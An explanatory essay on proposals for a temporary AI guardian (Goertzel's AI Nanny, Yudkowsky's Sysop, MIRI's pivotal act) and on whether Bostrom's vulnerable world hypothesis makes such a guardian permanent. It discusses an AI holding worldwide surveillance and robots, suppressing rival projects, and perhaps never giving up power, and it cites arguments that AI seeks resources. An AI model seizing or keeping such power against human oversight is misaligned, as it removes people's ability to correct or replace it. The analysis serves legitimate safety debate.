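# Whether an AI guardian can be temporary if catastrophic threats never expire

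## Proposals for a temporary AI guardian

An AI guardian is an AI powerful enough to prevent global catastrophes, including by stopping other people from building dangerous AI. Several writers have proposed building one that would give up its powers after a limited time. It is unclear whether the guardian could ever do so if the means of causing a catastrophe remain available forever.

The proposals come mostly from researchers and futurists who expected machines to overtake human intelligence, an event they call the Singularity. They worried that people might learn to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task, well before they learned to build one they could trust. A guardian would hold back the dangerous technologies while people worked on the harder problem of building a trustworthy superintelligence, and then give up its powers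 at a point known as the handoff. The proposals differ a good deal on when the handoff comes and who receives the power.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel described a mildly superhuman machine with an explicit expiry date that would protect people from themselves and their technology. He chose the name "AI Nanny" because a nanny looks after children until they grow up and then leaves.

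Goertzel arrived at the Nanny by ruling out three alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had suggested giving up selected dangerous technologies and keeping the rest, but Goertzel doubted that slow-moving governments could enforce this. Bill Joy and Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt. Goertzel thought that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would treat it as an opportunity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wanted to go straight to "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals stay good for humans however much it rewrites itself. Goertzel objected that nobody had any idea how to do that. This left the Nanny, a machine that could enforce restraint and seemed to need less new science than Friendly AI.

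Its intelligence would sit somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to powerful surveillance systems across the world, online and physical. It would control a very large number of robots and have connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its design would include an explicit set of goals, and it would pick whichever actions it calculated would serve them best. Goertzel listed seven:

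- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals
- a strong inhibition against changing its general intelligence quickly
- a mandate to hand over control, within 200 years, to an AI that surpasses it in intelligence
- a mandate to help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods such as food and housing
- a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals
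- a strong inhibition against doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew beforehand
- a mandate to listen when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals

The first two entries keep the guardian from becoming a superintelligence, which it exists to postpone. The fifth lets it restrain rival projects, meaning efforts to build a superintelligence outside its control. Goertzel expected the guardian to spot these easily, much as a clever adult could supervise a room full of chimpanzees working on creative projects.

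The third entry is the handoff, in which the Nanny gives way to a more intelligent AI. This ends one machine's tenure, but the protective function (the work of detecting and stopping catastrophic acts, whoever does it) could well continue under the successor. Nothing in the plan returns an unguarded world to human beings after 200 years.

Goertzel called his own idea odious, but defended it by comparing it with government, which he also found offensive but thought necessary. He argued that people could do without government in the Stone Age, when they were few and had few dangerous technologies, but can't now. The comparison fits a temporary guardian poorly, because few people expect governments to dissolve once their citizens have matured. His reasons for having a government, human nature and dangerous technology, would also still apply to the Nanny after 200 years.

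### The five premises

Goertzel set out his argument as five premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology, even if they want to.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and to head off the most dangerous events.
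4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI, or any other technology, with a predictably high chance of launching a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He counted the first four as factual claims, likely though uncertain, and the fifth as a value judgement.

The second and fifth premises are hard to reconcile. If destruction keeps getting easier, the case for a guardian is stronger in year 200 than in year 1. Goertzel saw "no reason to assume this trend will reverse, halt or slow", and the trend is central to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to the third premise, people's own ability to keep watch declines over the same period. Yet the fifth premise rules out the obvious remedy, a restraint that lasts as long as the danger.

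The fourth premise is meant to resolve the conflict between the second and the fifth. Two centuries of protected research would produce a superintelligence that people can trust, and it would deal with the threat of destruction that is easy to cause from then on. That would end the conflict, but if the research fails, the second premise is a reason to keep the Nanny running and the fifth is a reason to switch it off.

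Goertzel replied that he had no idea what would happen after the 200 years, and that this was the point, because people would by then know far more about what is possible. He hoped, among other things, that there would be several copies of himself, some still roughly human and others merged with powerful AI minds, but he did not offer his hopes as a plan. If the hard problems were still unsolved, he suggested, people could launch the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, or relaunch it with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control if anyone had thought of one by then.

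Renewing the 200-year term whenever the problem remains unsolved changes the proposal, because the term then lasts until someone solves the problem, and nobody knows how long that will take. The original mandate also requires the Nanny to cede control to a more intelligent AI by a deadline, without requiring that the successor be trustworthy. If the only candidates in year 200 are dangerous, someone has to override the mandate before it takes effect, but the Nanny has a strong inhibition against changing its goals. Its instruction to listen to thoughtful critics might be enough to get around this, though Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret that instruction.

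Goertzel called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary and said he had included it for convenience of discussion. He also wavered over whether it was a deadline or a fixed term. "Within 200 years" would allow an early handoff, but when he considered researchers solving Friendly AI after only 20 years, he accepted that everyone would have to wait another 180 and recommended patience. He replied only "Oops" to the worry that someone might spot a fatal flaw soon after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake.

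A year later, Goertzel (2012) also considered a permanent Nanny in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity comes in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that humans or human-level AIs will have given up trying. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one way this could happen. He allowed for a Nanny that delays the Singularity until people understand it better and for one that prevents it for ever, an outcome his fifth premise had called undesirable.

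### Would it leave, and could anyone build it?

Some critics doubted that the Nanny would step down when its time was up. Goertzel replied that the corrupting effect of power is a feature of human psychology rather than of minds in general. The critics also cited Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their purpose. Goertzel thought that argument was mainly evolutionary and applied only to an AI competing with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. That reading is doubtful, because resources and survival help with almost any goal, even without competitors. His better defence is that leaving on time is itself one of the Nanny's goals. This works only if the programmers have specified the goals correctly, which he conceded was a tough problem without a perfect solution.

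That concession bears on the fourth premise, on which everything else depends. Goertzel had already rejected as wholly implausible the claim that a Nanny is harder to build than a Friendly AI. He argued that keeping goals intact through radical self-improvement raises deep philosophical and technical problems, while the Nanny is "merely" a huge engineering project. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a more moderate objection in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), a chapter on the prospects of superhuman AI. The LessWrong wiki, a reference work kept by an online forum on AI and rationality, summarises their objection as being that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI.

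A machine that barely modifies itself avoids the problem of staying friendly through many rewrites, but its designers must still say what they want in terms that a cleverer mind will interpret correctly. A Nanny that controls the world's robots and cameras could do enormous harm if it got this wrong. The objection also weakens the case for a temporary guardian. If people must solve most of Friendly AI before they can safely launch the Nanny, much less work remains for the 200 years, and it might be simpler to finish that work and skip the Nanny.

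### The Sysop

Ten years before Goertzel's essay, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a guardian with no expiry date. It distinguished a Transition Guide, a Friendly superintelligence that gets humanity across the Singularity, from a Sysop (system operator), a superintelligence that serves as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Yudkowsky thought the Guide would probably become a Sysop, which he called "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask the Sysop for nearly anything, but it would refuse to kill someone for them or to give them more than their share of resources.

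Yudkowsky's reasons start from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded human minds live peacefully in separate communities called polises, with no overseer. He did not believe the peace would last, because one aggressor is enough to start a war, and he left open whether attack or defence wins at the limit of technology. If defence wins, he argued, nobody outside can stop a polis whose rulers create and torture trillions of minds. And if each new superintelligence founds a polis with its own rules, most will be good and a few will keep to themselves, but eventually one will be an aggressor that swallows everyone who lacks an existing superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up.

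Neither problem fades with time, and the card-turning problem grows with every new mind. *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, a mailing-list post, also argued from rivalry. It said that if a thousand people each want to become a superintelligence and fight it out, each has a 0.1% chance of winning, so the only course with a real prospect of working is to create one trusted Sysop.

Although all this suggests a permanent guardian, Yudkowsky did not make permanence part of the design. He did expect the Sysop to spread from the solar system to all of human space, and to keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth even if the planet became a refuge for people who wanted no part in any of this. But he wrote that the Sysop was a means, and that its desirability depended on predictions about what would happen with and without it. If someone showed that the two problems were unreal, or that a Sysop would not help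 with them, there would be no reason to have one.

In March 2001, a correspondent of Yudkowsky's named Jim Fehlinger warned that the Sysop might eventually go wrong in some unforeseen way, unless its makers had programmed it to stop once those in its care reached a certain level of development. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected the idea of programming an end. He described a Sysop as a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded that a Sysop is needed, and said it would drop the role if the arrangement broke down. He thought the sort of catastrophe that could cause such a breakdown was totally implausible.

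The Sysop's role would end if a condition were met, but the AI itself would judge whether it had been, and the man who proposed the Sysop did not expect that ever to happen. Even if the role ended, the superintelligence would still exist with the same abilities, and would only have decided to use them differently.

Other readers objected to the enforcement itself. One argued, in an exchange in *Re: fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, that absolute control is evil whoever exercises it. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics are evil, and complained that people kept confusing the Sysop, a speculation, with the principles of Friendly AI. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing* he listed several ways a world might prevent anyone from hurting another person without consent. A Sysop might foresee the violation and block it, the basic rules of a simulated environment might not permit it, or an early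 superintelligence might have adjusted the laws of physics and then done nothing more. He doubted that the difference mattered much to the people living under the rule. It does matter for how long a guardian must serve, because in the last case the protection would continue without an active guardian.

### One task, then a stable period

By 2017 Yudkowsky's institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a much smaller task in mind for the first powerful AI. In a fundraising and strategy update, MIRI (2017) worked backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before.

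MIRI argued that nobody can say with confidence what the best long-run future looks like, and that anyone who rushes to fix one in place will probably make catastrophic mistakes. On this view, humanity first needs a *stable period* in which people can improve their judgement and learn how to align fully autonomous AI, or make it reliably pursue what they intend. A stable period is impossible while artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the full range of intellectual work, threatens to destroy everyone within a few decades, because people would be making irreversible choices under time pressure. MIRI expected that ending this *acute risk period* would take a new technology, and thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.

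The last link is "minimal aligned AGI", a system with only the capabilities that those tasks require. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and each extra capability to make it harder. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explained that "minimal" referred only to capabilities, after some readers took it to mean a minimum of safety work. It also explained that the chain listed the steps MIRI would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. Other readers had taken the chain for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was not itself trying to build AGI.

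The act that ends the acute risk period is now called a *pivotal act*. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that builds tiny self-replicating machines, which melt all graphics processors (the chips developers use to train AI) and do nothing else. He uses it to show the scale of act required, and says he has something else in mind that would be easier to do safely. He considers the act urgent because he guesses that, at best, only a few developers would have AGI for between three months and two years before too many others caught up.

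This partly answers Muehlhauser and Salamon. An AI that performs one physical task without side effects needs to understand far less of what people value than a Nanny that must abolish disease and govern by majority sentiment. People could also watch it more closely and switch it off sooner. How much easier it would be to make safe is still a guess, because its task must stop every other developer on Earth, and a machine capable of that is dangerous if it misunderstands even a narrow instruction.

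The proposal also separates the AI's work from the stable period, whereas Goertzel had kept them together. The work might be over in months, while the stable period lasts until people have reached conclusions they can rely on, which could take far longer. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill imagine a similar period, the "long reflection", lasting a very long time. But MIRI's chain goes straight from ending the danger to the stable period, with no separate step for keeping the danger from coming back. Melted processors can be replaced, and there are other ways to compute. Unless the act's effects last through the whole period, somebody has to stand ready to repeat it, and the AI and the people who operate it then make up a guardian.

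In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy because it thought governments might now act to forestall unaligned AI. Its goal stayed the same, and it wrote of a possible "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period".

### Three ways to set the term

The LessWrong wiki describes an AI Nanny that could hold back the Singularity until a set time has passed, until set conditions are met, or permanently. The same three options apply to AI guardians in general.

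A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, and people can hold the guardian to it. But moving from year 199 to year 200 doesn't in itself make the world safer. If people solve the problem early, they wait for no reason. If they solve it late, they lose their protection while they still need it or, as in Goertzel's fallback, the countdown starts again.

A condition ties the handoff to whether people still need the guardian, but someone has to judge whether it has been met. The Sysop would make that judgment itself, so people would have to trust its opinion. In MIRI's stable period, the judges would presumably be the people in charge of the AI, who might have their own reasons for deciding that the condition has not been met. Some conditions may also be out of reach. People could meet the condition "researchers know how to build a trustworthy successor" by working on it, but "nobody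 can cause a catastrophe any more" may be impossible to achieve.

The remaining option is to set no term and limit the guardian's powers instead. One such proposal is the night-watchman superintelligence, which would keep the peace and leave other decisions to people. Goertzel's Nanny would be poorly suited to this role because its mandate is to suppress any technology that threatens its other goals, and a machine with that mandate would decide more of the future the longer it stayed.

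## Cheap mass destruction and the vulnerable world hypothesis

A guardian that has to stay until nobody can cause a catastrophe may have to stay for ever, because people cannot undo a discovery. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial technologies), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed ones). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for this, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. If the urn contains a black ball and research continues, people will eventually draw it, and they will not be able to put it back.

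Goertzel had argued from a steady trend towards easier destruction. Bostrom needs only one bad discovery, which could come with little warning.

### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

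In this imaginary history, Szilard first tries to keep the secret, but he can't persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads it. Even if he persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, many physicists left idle by the ban wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover it independently. The government could try to control the ingredients instead, but people would hide their batteries, and broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time.

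In Bostrom's optimistic ending, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance. Anyone caught with forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb.

Even this collapse would not end the threat. The survivors would pass the knowledge down, and it would become usable again as soon as their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass and generate electricity. If they forgot it, they would rediscover it when they returned to nuclear physics. The story is not evidence that nature contains such a shortcut, and Bostrom does not present it as evidence.

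### The hypothesis and its terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The only exception is a civilisation that "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is Bostrom's name for a world order much like the present one, and it has three features:

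- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
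- Diverse motivations. A large number of people and states act on a recognisably human range of motives. Many of them largely pursue their own interests, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The word "anarchic" usually describes relations between states. Bostrom also applies it to individuals, because even well-run states fail to prevent some murders. That degree of disorder is bearable as long as a murderer can kill only a few people.

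"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion, which, as a share of the population, is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

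Bostrom set the threshold below human extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thought even people who distrust government surveillance would accept far more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. An argument for the weaker version doesn't establish the stricter one, so someone who wants a guardian only to prevent extinction needs more evidence than someone who wants it to prevent devastation.

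Civilisation could survive even if the hypothesis is true, because people might leave the default condition in time. The hypothesis predicts that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point" but does not specify how long the danger will last after that, so anyone arguing that the threat is permanent needs a further premise.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario is an example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology, the less easy it has to be to use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities might well survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that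 kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Such teams are plausible, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives, such as states, have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower acquired submarines that the other could not reliably destroy, so neither could expect to attack and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track, whichever side struck first might have survived fairly well, and each side's fear of the other could have led to a war that neither wanted. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligence could create similar incentives.

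Type-2b vulnerabilities come from many people each doing something slightly harmful for ordinary reasons. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and burning fuel for convenience or profit heats the planet by 15 or 20°C.

Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people would accept by mistake. For instance, a physics experiment might turn the planet into strange matter. Physicists have judged the chance negligible, but calculations can contain errors. Scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

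Some of these dangers last longer than others. The risk of a strangelet-type accident is settled when people first try the technology. The temptation to strike first can disappear if submarines become harder to find or the two states become friends. The "easy nukes" danger is much harder to remove, since it persists as long as the knowledge survives and a few people in a large population want to use it. It is therefore the strongest reason to think that a guardian's work would never end.

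### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction by any punishment. In a population of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. Civilisation could not survive if each of them destroyed a city.

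General good sense is no protection, because the number of attackers stays the same however sensible the other 999,999 people in every million are. Deterrence fails with people who don't care what happens to them afterwards. Policing can stop such people, but it has to be extraordinarily reliable. If the police caught 99 per cent of 8,000 attackers, 80 would get through, and if they caught 99.9 per cent, 8 would. Eight ruined cities would be horrific but would not end civilisation, whereas eight releases of a disease that could kill billions might.

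Persuasion and better mental health care might shrink the residual, but Bostrom thinks that halving it would cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, so nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number lies somewhere between 1 and 8,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Cutting the residual from 8,000 to 4,000 then prevents a catastrophe only if it would take more than 4,000 attackers. The range from 4,000 to 8,000 covers about 0.3 of the 3.9 orders of magnitude between 1 and 8,000, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent.

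The figure of one in a million is a guess at how many people would use such a weapon if they could. The risk depends on how many of them could. If a technology requires a skill that one person in a thousand has, and the skill is unrelated to the motive, only 8 of the 8,000 could use it. Bostrom expects that some black balls would at first require special equipment and expertise, and that screening the staff of a few laboratories could help for several years, until the technology became easy enough for anyone to use.

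### Does AI give novices the skill?

Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field in which a discovery could suddenly make mass destruction widely available. Biosecurity researchers now worry that AI could supply the skill most people lack. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results from a test of 322 difficult questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts who took portions of it averaged 22 per cent, while novices with AI assistance scored 28 per cent. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, stressed in the same article that knowing the answer to a question does not mean being able to do the work.

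Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices carry out laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

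The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

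The trial could easily have missed a real effect of AI. So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. However, every participant had a fully equipped laboratory, and nobody had to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project, so even the few who finished were far from working unaided. Hong and colleagues warned that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

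The models are also out of date. Participants used the leading systems of mid-2025, with two newer ones added in the last few weeks of the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a think-tank. For one of the tasks, they compared the participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got past the task's planning stage and that most of them then failed in the lab work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded, so bad advice may explain a good part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill.

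Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. They did not run a new trial, and novices may still be unable to act on better answers. But the reassuring 2025 result depended partly on errors that developers have since fixed, so it is a poor guide to how many people could do such work in future. If that number rises, the 8,000 matter more, even if nobody's motives change.

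### When a vulnerability closes

Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In "easy nukes", the period of danger opens when somebody discovers the easy method. It can close if people develop a technology that makes it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilisation loses the ability to produce the explosions, which he calls technological regress. Regress is a dismal remedy and may not work, since a society too primitive to build new weapons could still have old ones.

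The world becomes permanently vulnerable if no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs. Bostrom thinks that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. The first condition is very demanding because it rules out every defence that anyone might ever invent. Failing to think of a defence doesn't show that none is possible, and a guardian that protected researchers for two centuries would give them much longer to look.

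Yet a temporary guardian can leave too early even if the vulnerability is not permanent. Bostrom also considers vulnerabilities that last a long time because adequate protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. If the guardian leaves after 200 years and the defence takes 500, people face the same danger for the 300 years in between as they would if no defence were possible. In a worse case he considers, destruction still has the advantage over defence even after technology has matured.

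Bostrom distinguishes closing a vulnerability from stabilising the world against it. The world is stable if changes to policing, governance or motives keep the vulnerability from leading to catastrophe, even if the dangerous technology still exists. An AI guardian that intercepts attackers stabilises the world without closing the vulnerability. To close it, the guardian or the people it protects would have to produce a defence that works without constant policing.

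### Why policing and global governance go together

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, police much more effectively, or govern the world much more effectively. He expects little from restricting technology in general, because ending invention everywhere is hardly realistic and, he thinks, would do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe itself. He sees more sense in avoiding particular lines of research and in speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the weapons they protect against. This gains time, but it is not a solution when destruction keeps its advantage over protection for long.

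Changing motives does little against "easy nukes", for the reasons already given. It could do more to prevent a first strike, because only a handful of states would need to become more peaceful. More specific measures all have gaps. Secrecy fails when others make the discovery independently, and materials can't be controlled if they are widely available.

This leaves two "governance gaps", in Bostrom's term. The first is that states can't prevent highly illegal acts by individuals and small groups as reliably as a black ball would require. The second is that states have no dependable way to cooperate with each other when each has a strong reason to cheat.

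A remedy for one gap doesn't fix the other. Perfect policing at home would not stop a government from launching a first strike, and Bostrom points out that stronger social control has helped states fight bloodier wars. Even a treaty that every government kept would not reveal a lone attacker in a private laboratory. Some dangers need both remedies. If one release of a disease could kill billions, every country would have to police its territory almost perfectly, because a single country that declined would expose all the others. Some countries would decline, perhaps out of respect for privacy, and only strong global governance could make them comply.

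He also doubts that people could wait for a clear warning before they build these capacities. Negotiations over arms control and climate have taken decades, and a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread online within days. The protection would have to exist before anyone knew which threat it was for. A guardian that leaves because it sees no current threat would ignore this point.

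Bostrom thinks that filling both gaps would let people stabilise the world against most vulnerabilities and safely continue research. He doesn't recommend this all things considered, and he acknowledges that the surveillance could help a despotic regime entrench itself. The paper doesn't propose an AI guardian, but one with the powers Goertzel gave his Nanny would fill both gaps, because it could watch individuals and overrule governments. Both gaps would reopen if the guardian left and nothing replaced it.

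### Three meanings of "never expires"

The claim that a catastrophic threat never expires could mean that the threat will always be possible, that it will always be likely, or that its probability is the same every year. The first is much easier to defend than the other two, and it doesn't imply either of them.

Nuclear war, for example, has been possible for as long as two countries have had nuclear weapons, and it will stay possible while people know how to make them. People who agree that it is possible can still disagree about how likely it has been. One estimate that Bostrom cites put the chance of the superpowers avoiding it below 50 per cent. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the probability had been very low throughout.

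The probability has also changed over time, if the usual account of the Cold War is right. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. Once both sides could reliably retaliate, the temptation to strike first weakened, although the weapons were as destructive as before. It could grow again, because better sensors and data processing may now expose forces that used to be safe from attack. So the yearly risk can fall and later rise again while the weapons stay the same.

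Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a more general reason to expect such changes. He calls simple, cheap methods of causing immense destruction "recipes for ruin" if they are almost impossible to govern. He first assumed that whether such recipes exist depends only on the laws of physics and the current level of technology, but he now thinks it also depends on accidents of history and on what else is in the world. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems respond to it. The harm a recipe could do can therefore rise or fall even if the recipe is never forgotten.

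According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, devastation becomes extremely likely at some level of technology if the default condition persists. Calling the vulnerability permanent adds the claim that the danger will not end on its own. Neither claim requires the yearly probability of devastation to be constant.

The differences matter in deciding whether a guardian can leave. If a catastrophe is merely possible, people might accept the risk, as they now accept the risk of nuclear war. If it remains extremely likely, a guardian that left would be abandoning them to a disaster that would probably come soon. Even a small yearly probability would make a catastrophe practically certain in the long run if it never fell below some fixed level above zero. But if the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough, people could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely, even if the catastrophe never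 becomes impossible.

### How far to believe it

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks that, on the available evidence, no one should be at all confident that it is false. His position supports preparing for a vulnerable world more than it supports assuming that we live in one.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it covers all possible future technologies and their combinations. A cheap invention that killed everyone would refute the rough opposite, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, but nobody would survive to observe this, and it wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The word "sufficiently" makes the hypothesis even harder to test. If people acquired terrible weapons and survived for a thousand years, a defender could say that they must have left the default condition "sufficiently", so survival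 would never count against the hypothesis without an independent measure of how much is sufficient.

Some people argue that if easy catastrophes were possible, one would have happened by now. Nielsen replies that this argument holds only for disasters that could have happened by chance. The number of possible arrangements of matter is so large that billions of years of random events have produced only a tiny fraction of them, while a scientist who understands the subject can search in the right direction. He imagines a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where ordinary fires can't start. Its inhabitants would think a world-consuming fire absurd until they learned enough chemistry to light one. He has not done the detailed calculations for this planet. The example shows at most that people can miss a danger because they don't know the relevant science, and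 it gives no reason to think that Earth has such a danger.

Nielsen also warns scientists against trying to prove that recipes for ruin exist, because proving it would mean producing one. The lack of public examples is therefore hard to interpret. Perhaps no such recipes exist, or perhaps the people best placed to find them have sensibly stopped looking or kept quiet.

Milan Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* raises a different objection, which is that the residual should not be treated as a fixed set of people. He argues that experiences turn people into would-be destroyers, and that totalitarian rule is one of the most important. Ye Wenjie is a young astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, oppressive surveillance could create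 more of the people it is supposed to catch. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, although he also draws on scholars of totalitarianism. Bostrom's arithmetic also weakens the objection. If halving the residual does little to reduce the risk, doubling it does little to increase it, at least while the number of attackers needed is so uncertain. Repression would matter more in a world with few potential attackers, where one more person could make the difference.

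Ćirković's main criticism is that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous. It could mean that development continues as haphazardly as it does now, or that it continues under some kind of direction. Bostrom's urn suggests haphazard development, in which people learn the colour of each ball only after drawing it. If that is what the hypothesis means, it could be true and people could still avoid disaster by steering research. If it also covers directed research, it is a much bolder claim, and the urn doesn't support it. Ćirković would have researchers map the "tech tree", the network of which technologies lead to which others, so that people could identify the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to how a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every detail of every part. He presents the mapping as an addition to Bostrom's framework.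 It would make the default condition less dangerous without requiring surveillance of everybody.

Bostrom anticipated some of this. He says that steering research makes little sense in the simple urn model, and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, with elastic bands joining some of them together. The mechanic comparison is also too optimistic, because mechanics work on machines that people designed and have repaired many times, whereas nobody has seen the unexplored part of the tech tree. A good map of it would also bring back Szilard's dilemma, because it would show attackers where to look. Even a government that knew which research to avoid would have to stop other governments from pursuing it, which requires much of the global governance that the world lacks.

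A successful map could greatly reduce the chance that anyone ever draws a black ball, but the ball would remain in the urn and somebody would still have to keep people away from it.

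## Why rival superintelligence projects stay possible

A guardian that prevented the invention of every other catastrophic technology would still have to stop other people from building a superintelligence. For the first few years, a rival project would probably be easier to prevent than a weapon that anyone can make at home, because only a few companies and governments can currently afford to try. But the cost keeps falling, and nobody knows how far it will fall.

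### What a rival needs

A rival project needs the knowledge to build a superintelligence, enough computing power to train it, people with the right skills, and enough secrecy to finish before the guardian intervenes.

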